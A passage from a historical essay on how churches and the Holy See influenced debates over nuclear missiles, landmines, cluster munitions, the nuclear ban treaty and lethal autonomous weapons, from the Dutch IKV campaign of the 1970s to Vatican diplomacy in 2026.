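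The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads, against Western Europe. In its "dual-track" decision of 12 December 1979, NATO agreed to station 572 new American missiles in five countries and meanwhile to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Netherlands was to receive 48 cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft.

### The Interchurch Peace Council

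The Dutch churches had founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV, its Dutch initials) in 1966 as an official body. According to a 1972 IKV paper, the Catholic bishops asked the peace movement Pax Christi to represent them on it, and the Protestant churches appointed their own delegates. For ten years the council's main work was an annual Peace Week, which churches around the country held in late September, according to Jim and Nancy Forest's *Hollanditis* (2019).

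In 1977 the IKV gave Peace Week a single demand, with the slogan "Help rid the world of nuclear weapons, beginning with the Netherlands". Mient Jan Faber, its secretary, later remembered the idea as coming from brainstorming after a disappointing Peace Week in 1976. *The Inter-Church Peace Council and the Nuclear Arms Race*, a Wilson Center study of the IKV's archive, traces it to a paper of January 1972 that raised the possibility of the Netherlands acting alone. The campaign began more than two years before NATO's missile decision, and its first target was the nuclear weapons already on Dutch soil.

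The IKV argued that thirty years of negotiations had not reduced nuclear weapons at all, so somebody had to act first. The IKV and Pax Christi favoured "small steps", in which one side makes a limited cut on its own and expects the other to do the same. Ben ter Veer, the IKV's chairman, thought the risk was limited. He wrote in March 1977 that if the Netherlands sent the weapons away and no disaster followed, the experience might even help East-West talks.

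In the Interchurch Peace Council's *IKV Messages 1976/1977* (1977), Faber set out how local groups should work to remove nuclear weapons from the Netherlands. He asked them to press parish councils for a position, which could go up to a synod or the bishops' conference, and to approach the local branches of political parties. He advised against another panel discussion on the pros and cons of nuclear weapons, because everybody would again be deeply alarmed and nothing would change. He wanted signatories of the IKV's manifesto to vote chiefly on whether a party promised to remove nuclear weapons. Dutch ministers could then tell their NATO colleagues that they had "no choice", because their voters insisted. Faber hoped that the Netherlands would be free of nuclear weapons within about ten years.

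Some Dutch people disputed the IKV's right to ask this of church members. *Een frisgewassen doedelzak* asked which religious principles obliged members to reach that conclusion and no other. Lay Catholic conservatives in America asked their bishops much the same question.

Boot's *Het leger onder vuur* (2014) reports that the number of local IKV groups rose from thirty to about a hundred after the 1977 Peace Week. Their immediate cause was the neutron bomb, a planned American warhead that would kill mainly by radiation. In February 1978 the Council of Churches, the joint body of the Dutch churches, wrote to the prime minister, Dries van Agt, to reject the weapon. His cabinet did not respond. In March the defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, resigned, saying that as a doctor he could not agree to such a weapon. The resignation may not have been a victory for the churches, however. Boot cites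 research by the historian L. van Damme that attributes it to Kruisinga's bad relations with his colleagues, who had made him keep his opinion to himself.

### Six years of postponement

The Wilson Center's *Explaining Dutch Reservations About NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision*, which draws on van Agt's papers, describes his attempts to change the missile plan. He argued that half as many missiles would be enough. The allies refused, although President Carter promised to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe. Accepting the plan outright would have lost van Agt enough Christian Democrat members of parliament to bring down his coalition, and polls suggested that a government further to the left would replace it. On 6 December 1979 he told Margaret Thatcher that "a mass psychotic movement" was washing over his country. He decided to endorse the plan but postpone the decision on the Dutch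 missiles for two years.

The IKV and its allies used the two years to organise mass demonstrations. On 21 November 1981 about 400,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam. The next month the cabinet postponed its decision again, because Soviet-American talks had only just begun. On 29 October 1983 at least half a million people demonstrated in The Hague. Tielen (2021), in *Voordat de bom(b) valt*, calls this the largest political demonstration in Dutch history. Bos, in *Dutch Peace Activist Mient Jan Faber Dies At 81*, credits Faber with launching both rallies.

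By 1984 the prime minister was Ruud Lubbers, another Christian Democrat. Time's *The Netherlands* reported that year that the left wing of his party, influenced by the IKV and European pacifism generally, was "poised to defect" in the coming missile vote. Losing the vote would have meant elections and probably a Labour-led government opposed to the missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dutch give go-ahead to Euromissile deployment*.

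On 1 June 1984 the Dutch cabinet decided that the Netherlands would take all 48 cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s, the number already deployed, on 1 November 1985. If Washington and Moscow had reached an agreement by then, the Netherlands would take a "reasonable share" of the missiles it allowed. The missiles would arrive in 1988, two years later than NATO had planned. Parliament narrowly approved the plan on 14 June.

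The formula resembles one of the IKV's small steps, since the Dutch held back and waited to see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. The resemblance may be accidental. The formula also gave Lubbers a way to accept the missiles later and blame Moscow. *Cruise Missiles and the Western Party System* (1986) interprets the decision as a way to deploy the missiles eventually while "disarming the potent peace movement".

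The IKV then started a national petition against the missiles. It drew 3,743,455 signatures in a country of about 14 million people, and campaigners handed them to parliament on 31 October 1985. *Het partijgebeuren*, a chronicle of Dutch party politics by Koeneman and Voerman, describes how badly the IKV and the CDA were getting on by then. The CDA refused to send a representative to a disarmament conference the IKV had helped to organise, and its parliamentary leader, Bert de Vries, suggested that the petition's wording was demagogic. Faber had been willing to soften the IKV's unconditional "no" to win over wavering Christian Democrats, but the activists whom the slogan had attracted would not let him.

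On 1 November, with NATO counting 441 Soviet SS-20s, the Dutch cabinet accepted the missiles. Lubbers wrote to parliament that Moscow was not prepared to match Dutch efforts at arms control and that further delay would call into question the country's reliability as an ally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Approve Missile Deployment Plan*. Six Christian Democrats voted against their own cabinet. The small right-wing parties, which were mainly orthodox Protestant and had some of the most devout voters in the country, supplied the missing votes. In February 1986 parliament approved the deployment treaty with the United States by 79 votes to 70.

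The doubters did obtain one concession later in November 1985, when the cabinet cut the wartime nuclear roles of Dutch forces from six to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Cut 6 Nuclear War Roles to Just 2*. Two squadrons of F-16 fighters and 13 Orion patrol aircraft lost their nuclear roles. The British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, called the cut "profoundly disturbing" and suggested that the Dutch had given in to protesters. Jacob de Ruiter, the Dutch defence minister, replied that without it he might not have got the missiles through parliament, according to a press report, *Netherlands criticised over nuclear reduction*.

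In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished this class of American and Soviet missiles, and the 48 missiles intended for the Netherlands never arrived.

### The Church of England

British church leaders faced a government that was much harder to influence. Thatcher's Conservatives had their own parliamentary majority and were fairly united on nuclear weapons, so a few rebels could not bring her down.

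In 1982 a Church of England working party under Bishop John Austin Baker published *The Church and the Bomb*. It concluded that just war principles forbid the use of nuclear weapons and that Britain should therefore give up its own. According to a summary by civilresistance.info, it proposed that Britain then withdraw in stages from other forms of reliance on them, ultimately including the American air and submarine bases. These proposals went much further than those of the American bishops, who accepted deterrence on conditions. The government rejected the recommendations in a parliamentary answer on 26 October 1982 (Hansard, 1982). Peter Blaker, a defence minister, said they would undermine deterrence and give the Soviet Union less reason to negotiate.

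The Church did not adopt them either. On 10 February 1983 its General Synod, the national assembly of bishops, clergy and lay members, rejected unilateral disarmament and turned instead to an amendment against the first use of nuclear weapons. Hugh Montefiore, the bishop of Birmingham, proposed the amendment, according to Learning on Screen's broadcast record *Synod debate on Church of England nuclear weapons report* (1983). Thatcher had reportedly been "angered and disturbed" by the report, but she called the debate "marvellous", according to the Church Times. The Synod had spared her a conflict with the established Church over Britain's own weapons. Cruise missiles arrived in Britain that November.

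In 2007 the Church of England's Synod declared that upgrading Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear system, was contrary to the spirit of the country's obligations in international law. The government went ahead, and the Church's *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) gave the early 2030s as the programme's expected completion date.

### The German churches

In West Germany, Protestant groups helped to organise the protests, which drew more than a million people in the autumn of 1983, according to *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* (Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues). The Protestant church as a whole was divided. Its 1981 memorandum on peace still allowed Christians to accept nuclear deterrence for the time being. The West German parliament voted for deployment in November 1983, and the first missiles arrived within days. Nehring (2012) disputes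 the claim, often made by opponents, that the protesters were tools of Moscow, and shows that activists argued among themselves about what "peace", "security" and "democracy" meant.

In East Germany the churches were almost the only large organisations outside the ruling party's control, so peace groups met in church buildings. Faber had noted in his 1977 circular that the East German Protestant church had protested against the militarisation of its own society, which he took as a sign of possible allies. In the early 1980s young East Germans wore a church badge with the biblical motto "swords into ploughshares", until the police and schools made them remove it. St Nicholas Church in Leipzig began weekly prayers for peace in 1982, and in 1989 the crowds that gathered after them helped to bring down the government. The churches did not stop the Soviet Union from stationing new missiles in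 East Germany after NATO's deployment began.

### Who deserves the credit

No Dutch cabinet adopted the IKV's demand for a country without nuclear weapons, and Lubbers said in 2013 that American nuclear bombs were still at Volkel air base. The government's declared position on the missiles moved from undecided in 1979 to acceptance in 1985. The six Christian Democrats who voted no are the likeliest cases of church influence on a vote, but they were under other pressures too. One of them, Beinema, had spoken three weeks earlier at a rally that Christian Democrats themselves had organised.

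The campaign had more effect on the weapons. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium received missiles and had to send them back under the treaty, but the Netherlands delayed their arrival for so long that it never received any. The cut in nuclear roles was a smaller result, but it is better documented because a minister publicly said it was needed to win votes in parliament.

Historians mostly explain the Dutch delay by coalition politics. In 1981 Walter Laqueur blamed an old Dutch tradition of neutralism, which he called "Hollanditis", a disease that might spread. Two years later the political scientist Richard Eichenberg compared polls across NATO and found that Dutch opinion was much like opinion elsewhere, with strong support for the alliance. He attributed the delay to fear of escalating protests and to divisions within the CDA. According to Tielen, Remco van Diepen's 2004 history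 of the dispute also stresses those divisions. The Wilson Center study attributes the postponements largely to public aversion, but more directly to the lack of a parliamentary majority. It adds that ministers also had doubts about the NATO plan.

The churches still deserve some credit, because the Dutch parliament lacked a majority for deployment only as long as some Christian Democrats shared the objections of the church members whom the IKV had organised, or feared losing their votes. But if public opinion was similar across Europe, it cannot alone explain why the Dutch held out longest. The same campaign would probably have achieved much less against Thatcher's majority. Faber later judged the campaign a great success as a protest movement and a failure as a political pressure group.

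The churches have a weaker claim to credit for the treaty. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides abolish these missiles, and Moscow refused. Brookings (2016) places the opening for an agreement between 1985 and 1987, after Gorbachev came to power. Reason's *The Left* argues that if Reagan had taken the peace movement's advice, there would have been no treaty or a worse one. One Dutch critic argues in *Van tegenstander bondgenoot?* that the IKV's campaign delayed the end of the Cold War.

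Such criticism usually rests on the argument that Moscow would not have given up its SS-20s if NATO had had nothing to trade for them. That is a serious objection to the outright refusal that the IKV wanted. It is a weaker objection to the delay that the Dutch government chose, since the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty although the Dutch missiles were not yet in place. But the Dutch delay did little harm to NATO's bargaining position only because the other four countries did not wait.

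## Landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban treaty, 1996 to 2026

The American and Dutch churches argued with governments that had nuclear missiles or were about to receive them. From the mid-1990s the Holy See and religious campaigners took part in a different kind of diplomacy, in which governments with little stake in a weapon wrote a treaty against it and hoped the rest would follow. For landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, a body that works by consensus could not agree on a ban, a group of willing states negotiated one elsewhere, and the major military powers stayed out. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons know that its supporters could take the same route.

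### Landmines

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention finished revising its protocol on mines. The new rules required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and armies to fence off those that did not destroy themselves, but they did not ban the weapon. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by asking them to come back the next year to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes there, so the United States could not block the treaty when it failed to win an exception for its mines in Korea. In December 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

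The Holy See added its signature to this Mine Ban Treaty on 4 December, and its ratification followed in February 1998, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. Less than five months before signing, it had joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, complaining that the convention's revised mines protocol was too weak.

Religious organisations also worked inside the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, including the Jesuit Refugee Service, which helped amputees in Cambodia. When the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine and worked with the Jesuits, accepted it on the campaign's behalf. The campaign had about a thousand member organisations, so any one member's contribution is hard to measure.

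### Why Norway turned against cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing and can go off later when somebody steps on them or picks them up. American Mennonites and Quakers, who had done relief work in Laos, campaigned against the weapon for decades with little result.

Norway's government changed this. In *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, Borrie (2012) reconstructed how it happened from nearly 90 interviews and American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. A centre-left coalition took office in October 2005 promising to work for an international ban. But the army still had artillery shells filled with bomblets, and it considered them acceptable as long as no more than 1% of the bomblets failed to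 explode. Norwegian People's Aid, a secular charity with roots in the labour movement, attacked this position in the press, and in June 2006 the defence minister suspended use of the shells until the army had tested them again.

In the test, on 18 September 2006, the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets, and 104 failed, a rate of about 1.1%. Israel had fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of its war with Hizbullah that summer, including a bomblet essentially identical to Norway's. Ove Dullum, a Norwegian military scientist, went there in October to investigate. He had expected a failure rate of around 1%, and came away believing that it was between 5% and 10%.

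A full salvo from one American rocket launcher of the period released 7,728 bomblets. A failure rate of 1% would leave about 77 of them unexploded on the ground, and a rate of 10% would leave more than 770. On 3 November Norway extended its suspension until there was an international ban.

Norway's change of position is well documented. Borrie explains it in almost entirely secular terms, with no role for the pope or the Norwegian churches. The factors Borrie describes are a change of government, a persistent charity, television reporters, a failed test and a war.

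### The failed mandate of 2006

In September 2006 the Holy See called for a moratorium on cluster munitions. On 25 October, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009), it joined Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden in proposing that the Convention's parties negotiate a binding instrument on the weapon. The proposal went to the Review Conference that opened in Geneva in November.

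China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States had maintained that existing law was enough. In the final week, according to Borrie, the British delegation insisted on a much weaker mandate, apparently on behalf of the other permanent members of the Security Council and a few other states. Under it, the parties would only "consider further the application and implementation of existing international humanitarian law". Mexico dissociated itself from this text, but neither it nor the Holy See nor any other supporter of stronger rules blocked it. Instead, 25 states, including the Holy See, joined a declaration calling for an agreement against the worst cluster munitions.

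On the second-to-last day of the conference, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would hold a meeting in Oslo to start work on a ban. The United States said it was "disappointed".

### The Holy See in the core group

Norwegian officials wanted a capable campaign coalition, other governments to help lead the process, and the humanitarian high ground. The Holy See could help with the last two because it had no weapons to defend and had diplomats in most capitals. Even so, Borrie places it at first only among the "interested" states, outside an inner circle of Norway, Mexico, New Zealand, Austria, Ireland and Sweden. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the core group that later ran the process was Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Sweden, which still had cluster bombs, was no longer included.

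At Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude by the end of 2008 a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The wording was deliberately ambiguous, so a government could sign while believing its own cluster munitions caused acceptable harm, and argue about the definition later. The phrase did not come from the Holy See. Norwegian ministers had used nearly the same words the previous November, and a Norwegian and a Mexican diplomat polished the declaration.

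The Holy See's delegates made their most detailed case against cluster munitions at the next meeting, in Lima in May 2007. They argued that a low failure rate did not make the weapon acceptable. They said that armies did not achieve rates of 1% or 2% on the battlefield, and that even 1% would mean many innocent victims and land that stayed dangerous for years. They asked governments not to accept "dogmatic affirmations about the legitimacy of cluster munitions". They also warned that the Convention would not gain credibility by doing nothing, or by taking formal steps that could not protect civilians.

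The argument about failure rates was sound and mattered because several governments hoped to exempt their newer bomblets by setting a reliability standard. But campaigners had already put it to the Norwegian government in August 2006, and Norway's own scientists had confirmed it that autumn. The Holy See repeated it to a wider audience, including many delegates who had never attended the technical meetings in Geneva.

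### The Dublin treaty and its exceptions

On 18 May 2008, the day before the final negotiations opened in Dublin, Pope Benedict XVI publicly asked governments to adopt a ban on cluster munitions. On 30 May, 107 states adopted a treaty that prohibits their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and obliges its members to clear contaminated land and help victims.

Britain's reversal was among the most important. In November 2006 its delegation led the resistance to a negotiating mandate, but on 28 May 2008 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. Common Dreams (2009), publicising a survey of 150 countries' policies, named France and Britain as major powers whose positions had shifted markedly. There are better explanations for Britain's change than Benedict's appeal, which came ten days before Brown's announcement. In November 2006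 the press had obtained a letter in which the development minister, Hilary Benn, questioned British policy. Diplomats and campaigners also knew that more than 2% of the bomblets in Britain's artillery shells had failed in a 2005 test.

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who led the Holy See's delegation, told Vatican Radio that it had played a "key" role as a bridge between groups of states. He was describing his own work, but he may well have been right. Canada and several European governments came to Dublin with serious objections to the draft but accepted the treaty, and somebody had to carry proposals between them and the states that wanted no exceptions. There is much less evidence that the Holy See persuaded them.

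Before Canada accepted the treaty, its delegates said they could not join if it exposed Canadian soldiers to prosecution for operations alongside American forces that still used cluster munitions. Borrie thinks the leaked cables support the view that the United States manufactured this problem to slow its allies down. Article 21 of the final text allows members to take part in such joint operations. When the Holy See ratified the treaty, it attached a declaration that joint operations do not suspend a member's obligations in any way. It later added that the treaty forbids members to let other countries store cluster munitions on their territory or carry them across it, and that the ban should cover investment in foreign producers. These are among the strictest readings any government has offered, but they do not bind other governments.

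Another exception in the treaty bears directly on autonomous weapons. A munition does not count as a cluster munition if it holds fewer than ten bomblets, each weighs more than four kilograms, each has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate it if it fails, and each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object". This allowed shells that release two bomblets over a battlefield, each of which searches for an armoured vehicle and fires at it. Negotiators accepted such weapons in 2008 because they leave few duds and, by finding their own targets, strike fewer civilians.

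### Who joined

The Holy See was one of four states that both signed and ratified the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 3 December 2008. Archbishop Dominique Mamberti said in Oslo that the Holy See wanted to send "a powerful political signal" and appealed to producers, exporters and potential users to join, according to VIS (2008), the Vatican's news service. By April 2009, 96 governments had signed, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had not.

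Several of these countries preferred a weaker protocol under the Convention that would have let them keep some of their stockpiles. In November 2008 the Holy See joined 25 other states in opposing a draft, calling it a step back from the Dublin standard. A last attempt failed in late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of them members of the new treaty, refused to join a consensus. "The bar set by the Oslo Convention is really high," said Tony D'Costa of Pax Christi Ireland, quoted in Insights' *cluster bomb accord derailed after failing to meet humanitarian concerns*. In this case, blocking a text helped the states that wanted more rules, because they already had a stronger treaty to protect, but the largest stockpilers remained under no specific restriction.

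The Holy See has been a diligent member of the treaty. It helped coordinate the treaty's general operation in 2011 and 2012. In 2013 Vatican City made the use of cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines in war punishable by at least 20 years in prison, although it has neither weapon. The Holy See has also been careful about anything that might put off new members. In a later statement it objected to new terminology in a proposed action plan, which it said would shift attention to "more political and ideological issues".

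Stigma has had some effect on states outside the treaties, but not a reliable one. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine despite the public misgivings of allies that had banned them.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a nuclear ban also faced a consensus rule, under which the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had not produced a treaty since 1996. So Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, food supplies and the climate, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. As in the Oslo process, governments would first establish the harm and then ask whether any use of the weapon could be lawful.

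The Holy See was especially active in Vienna. Pope Francis wrote in a message that nuclear deterrence "cannot be the basis for an ethics of fraternity" among peoples. Tomasi told delegates that nuclear weapons affect everybody, including countries under an ally's "nuclear umbrella" (text in Clarke 2014). The Holy See also circulated a paper arguing that it was time to question the old moral distinction between possessing and using nuclear weapons. The paper argued that John Paul II had accepted deterrence in 1982 only as a step towards disarmament, but the nuclear powers had made it permanent.

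In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 governments meeting in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Holy See, which has a vote at UN conferences of this kind, voted in favour. It signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, as Auza noted in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza*.

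None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. Its government had not wanted to attend, but parliament required it to after a petition by PAX and others. PAX is a peace organisation with church roots, the successor to the Interchurch Peace Council and the Dutch branch of Pax Christi. The campaign had wanted more than attendance. The government continued to oppose the treaty, which it said was incompatible with its NATO obligations.

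Other Catholic-majority countries divided in the same way. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and most of Latin America voted for the treaty in 2017, while France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Belgium, Poland and Lithuania, all NATO members, stayed away from the vote. The first group had no nuclear ally to offend, and the Latin American states had accepted a nuclear-free zone long before. NATO membership therefore predicts how a government behaved far better than its people's religion does.

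### Francis on possession

On 10 November 2017 Francis told a Vatican conference on disarmament that any use of nuclear weapons would have catastrophic effects on people and the environment. Because of these effects and the risk of an accidental explosion, he said, the threat of their use "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He added that the weapons serve a mentality of fear that affects the whole human race, not only the countries in a conflict.

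This went beyond anything an earlier pope had taught. Some Catholics thought Francis was applying John Paul II's conditions for deterrence and had found that the nuclear powers failed to meet them. Others thought he had abandoned those conditions, since an act that deserves condemnation in itself does not become acceptable when negotiations go well. His reference to accidents slightly supports the first reading, because it bases the judgement partly on circumstances that could change. Francis removed much of the doubt in Hiroshima in November 2019, when he called possessing nuclear weapons immoral.

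Francis's statement also did not settle whether a government that accepted it should disarm at once or only together with its rivals. He favoured negotiated disarmament and gave no instruction to Catholics who serve on missile submarines. American, British and French policy did not change.

The Holy See continued to promote the nuclear ban treaty. In 2024 its Mission in New York called the treaty "a beacon of hope and progress" and urged every state to join. Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical is less confident, warning in paragraph 194 that the treaty risks remaining "largely symbolic". On 30 November 2026, at the treaty's first review conference, Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis said that the treaty's significance "cannot be overstated". He also warned that artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems would shorten the time for human decisions and increase the risk of unintended escalation.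 Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat hails importance of Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a report on the speech, lists 70 ratifications, none of them by a nuclear power.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Rejecting deterrence required little of these governments, since very few of them rely on it.

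### Lithuania and Poland leave

The landmine treaty required more of its members, because many had mines and destroyed them. In 2024 the Holy See Mission looked forward to "a successful Fifth Review Conference" that November. Within a year, five members had given notice of withdrawal from the treaty.

In September 2024 Lithuania became the first country to give notice that it would leave the cluster munitions treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia was using the weapon in Ukraine and that Lithuania needed every effective means of defence. On 18 March the defence ministers of Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and Estonia jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and promised to keep respecting international humanitarian law. Finland later moved to leave the landmine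 treaty too.

In May 2025 the Lithuanian parliament approved withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty by 107 votes to none, with three abstentions. In June the lower house of the Polish parliament did the same by 413 to 15. Lithuania's membership ended on 27 December 2025 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The treaty's rules partly explain the timing. A withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, so a government that expects to need mines has to leave in peacetime.

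Both countries have Catholic majorities, and in Poland the Church has often had political power, but the withdrawals met little resistance in parliament. In October 2025, after all five governments had given notice, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia told a UN committee that the withdrawals were of grave concern because mines leave "a deadly legacy long after conflicts have ended", according to LiCAS News' *Holy See*. A year later, another Vatican diplomat was "deeply concerned" by withdrawals from two treaties, including the landmine ban, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties*. No government reversed its decision. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* reported that Europe was planning for anti-personnel mines again.

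Poland's record suggests that its commitment was always conditional. It signed the landmine treaty in 1997 but ratified only in 2012, when war with Russia seemed remote, and it never joined the cluster munitions treaty. Lithuania's record is harder to reconcile with the belief that the Holy See's example influences Catholic governments, because Lithuania joined both treaties and then left both.

These members have the most reason to be afraid, and a norm that fails among them may still hold elsewhere. Norway also belongs to NATO and borders Russia, but in 2025 it decided to stay in the landmine treaty. Most Norwegian Christians are Lutheran, and the country is among the more secular in Europe. Its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, so staying was less risky than for countries more exposed to Russia. It had also helped to create the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.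 Espen Barth Eide, the foreign minister who defended the decision, had been a deputy defence minister when Norway began the Oslo process on cluster munitions.

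## The Holy See's case against autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2021

The Holy See began arguing against autonomous weapons before most armies had any, whereas the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions gained momentum only after those weapons had been killing civilians for decades. Its delegation spoke in Geneva on 14 November 2013, at the meeting where the Convention's parties first agreed to discuss the subject. Over the next eight years, the Holy See went from supporting a discussion to asking for a ban. Governments came to agree with several of its premises but did not adopt the ban.

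### From drones to a prohibition

Tomasi (2013) spent most of that first speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, on armed drones flown by remote control. In the one paragraph he gave to autonomous weapons, he said that pre-programmed systems could not make moral judgements over life and death. He also backed the French chair's plan for a mandate "to start thinking" about such weapons. His requests concerned drones: more openness about strikes, clearer accountability, and operators with enough training and time to make sound decisions.

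This speech already contained most of the later case against autonomous weapons. Tomasi asked who answers for an unlawful strike when a machine has done part of the targeting, whether war becomes more attractive when one side faces little risk, and what happens once the technology spreads. But he was asking about weapons with a human pilot, so his objections were not only to autonomy.

At the first informal meeting of experts, in May 2014, Tomasi said that machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. His text is in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a collection printed in November 2017 with a preface by two members of the Geneva delegation. He urged governments to act before the technology spread, as the Convention's parties had done with blinding lasers in 1995. He did not use the word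 "ban" or "prohibit", though campaigners soon listed the Holy See among the first states to want a ban. In November 2014, the Holy See (2014) told the parties that a purely military view of the subject would be "artificially reductive" and that they should eventually decide on measures.

The Holy See made its request for a ban explicit in April 2015, when Tomasi said it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio 2015). In a ten-page paper on ethical questions, the delegation explained that it wanted to prohibit the combination of a capacity to kill with a possible loss of effective control, rather than autonomy as such. It noted that this could cover some merely automatic weapons.

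"Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", the delegation's working paper of 7 April 2016, offered a way to tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. The criteria were whether a human supervises the machine and can switch off its autonomous mode, whether people know everything the machine might do, and whether they know where it will work, including who is there and what could happen. The delegation's example was an unarmed robot sent to repair a nuclear power plant. The site has clear boundaries, but if the robot can reprogram itself, nobody can be sure what it will do there.

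Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, presented this paper on 11 April and asked the parties to prohibit the weapons, with that December's Review Conference in view. He argued that governments had usually restricted weapons only after a disaster, and that prevention would save more lives. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), governments at the meeting, including the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel, generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The absence of such weapons might have made a ban easy to accept, since nobody would have had to destroy anything, but it also allowed governments to argue that it was too early to decide.

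The delegation was inconsistent about what it wanted to ban. Under the 2016 criteria, meaningful human control requires supervision, fully known behaviour and a fully known environment, and few weapons used in a real battle would meet them. In their preface to the 2017 collection, the two delegation members wrote instead of prohibiting research on "innovative" armed robots, which learn and act without any supervision and might abandon the objectives that commanders set. That is a much smaller class of weapons, and one that commanders would not want. A government could support a ban on them without giving up anything it planned to buy, whereas a ban based on the 2016 criteria would have covered weapons that governments already had.

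### Jurkovič and the public conscience

The Review Conference of December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts but did not ask it to negotiate a ban. At the group's first meeting, in November 2017, Jurkovič warned against giving a robot an "electronic personality", meaning legal status like that of a person. The European Parliament had suggested a similar idea for civilian robots that February. Jurkovič said that a machine is "only a complex set of circuits" and can never be a morally responsible agent. Mauri reviewed the delegation's interventions up to 2019 in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and found that Jurkovič then turned from ethics towards law.

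In April 2018 Jurkovič said that autonomous weapons might accept behaviour that breaks no rule but that morality and the public conscience forbid. That August his delegation cited the Martens Clause in the Convention's preamble, the source of the phrase "public conscience", and called the clause a "crucial regulating compass". The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at The Hague in 1899. According to Mauri, it began as a vague compromise in a quarrel over whether armies could execute civilians who took up arms against an occupier. In March 2019 Jurkovič asked how autonomous weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", as CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019) reported.

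The clause was useful to the Holy See because it let the delegation present a moral conviction as something the parties had already accepted in law. Mauri thinks the clause is more than preamble rhetoric, since it rejects the idea that an army may do whatever no treaty forbids. Not everyone who wanted a ban relied on existing law. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a committee of academics who favour robot arms control, a campaigner argued that the new threat required a new principle of human control, which could not necessarily be derived from existing law or philosophy. This position is more candid, but it is harder to use in a body where any government can refuse a new rule.

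### Judgement that nobody can program

The Holy See's first premise is that obeying the law of war takes a kind of judgement that no program has. In the 2016 paper, the delegation accepted for the sake of argument that a machine might tell fighters from civilians. But it denied that a machine could weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, because that involves "unquantifiable concepts".

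The Holy See set out this argument more fully in its 2015 paper. It drew on what Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas called "prudence", the ability to apply general knowledge to a particular situation, which people acquire through experience. The delegation compared the soldier to a judge, who must deal with vague terms, gaps in the law and conflicting rules. Sometimes a judge or soldier must break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit, and the delegation asked how anyone could program a system to violate its own rules. It did not think machine learning would help, since somebody would still have to decide which past situations the machine should treat as precedents.

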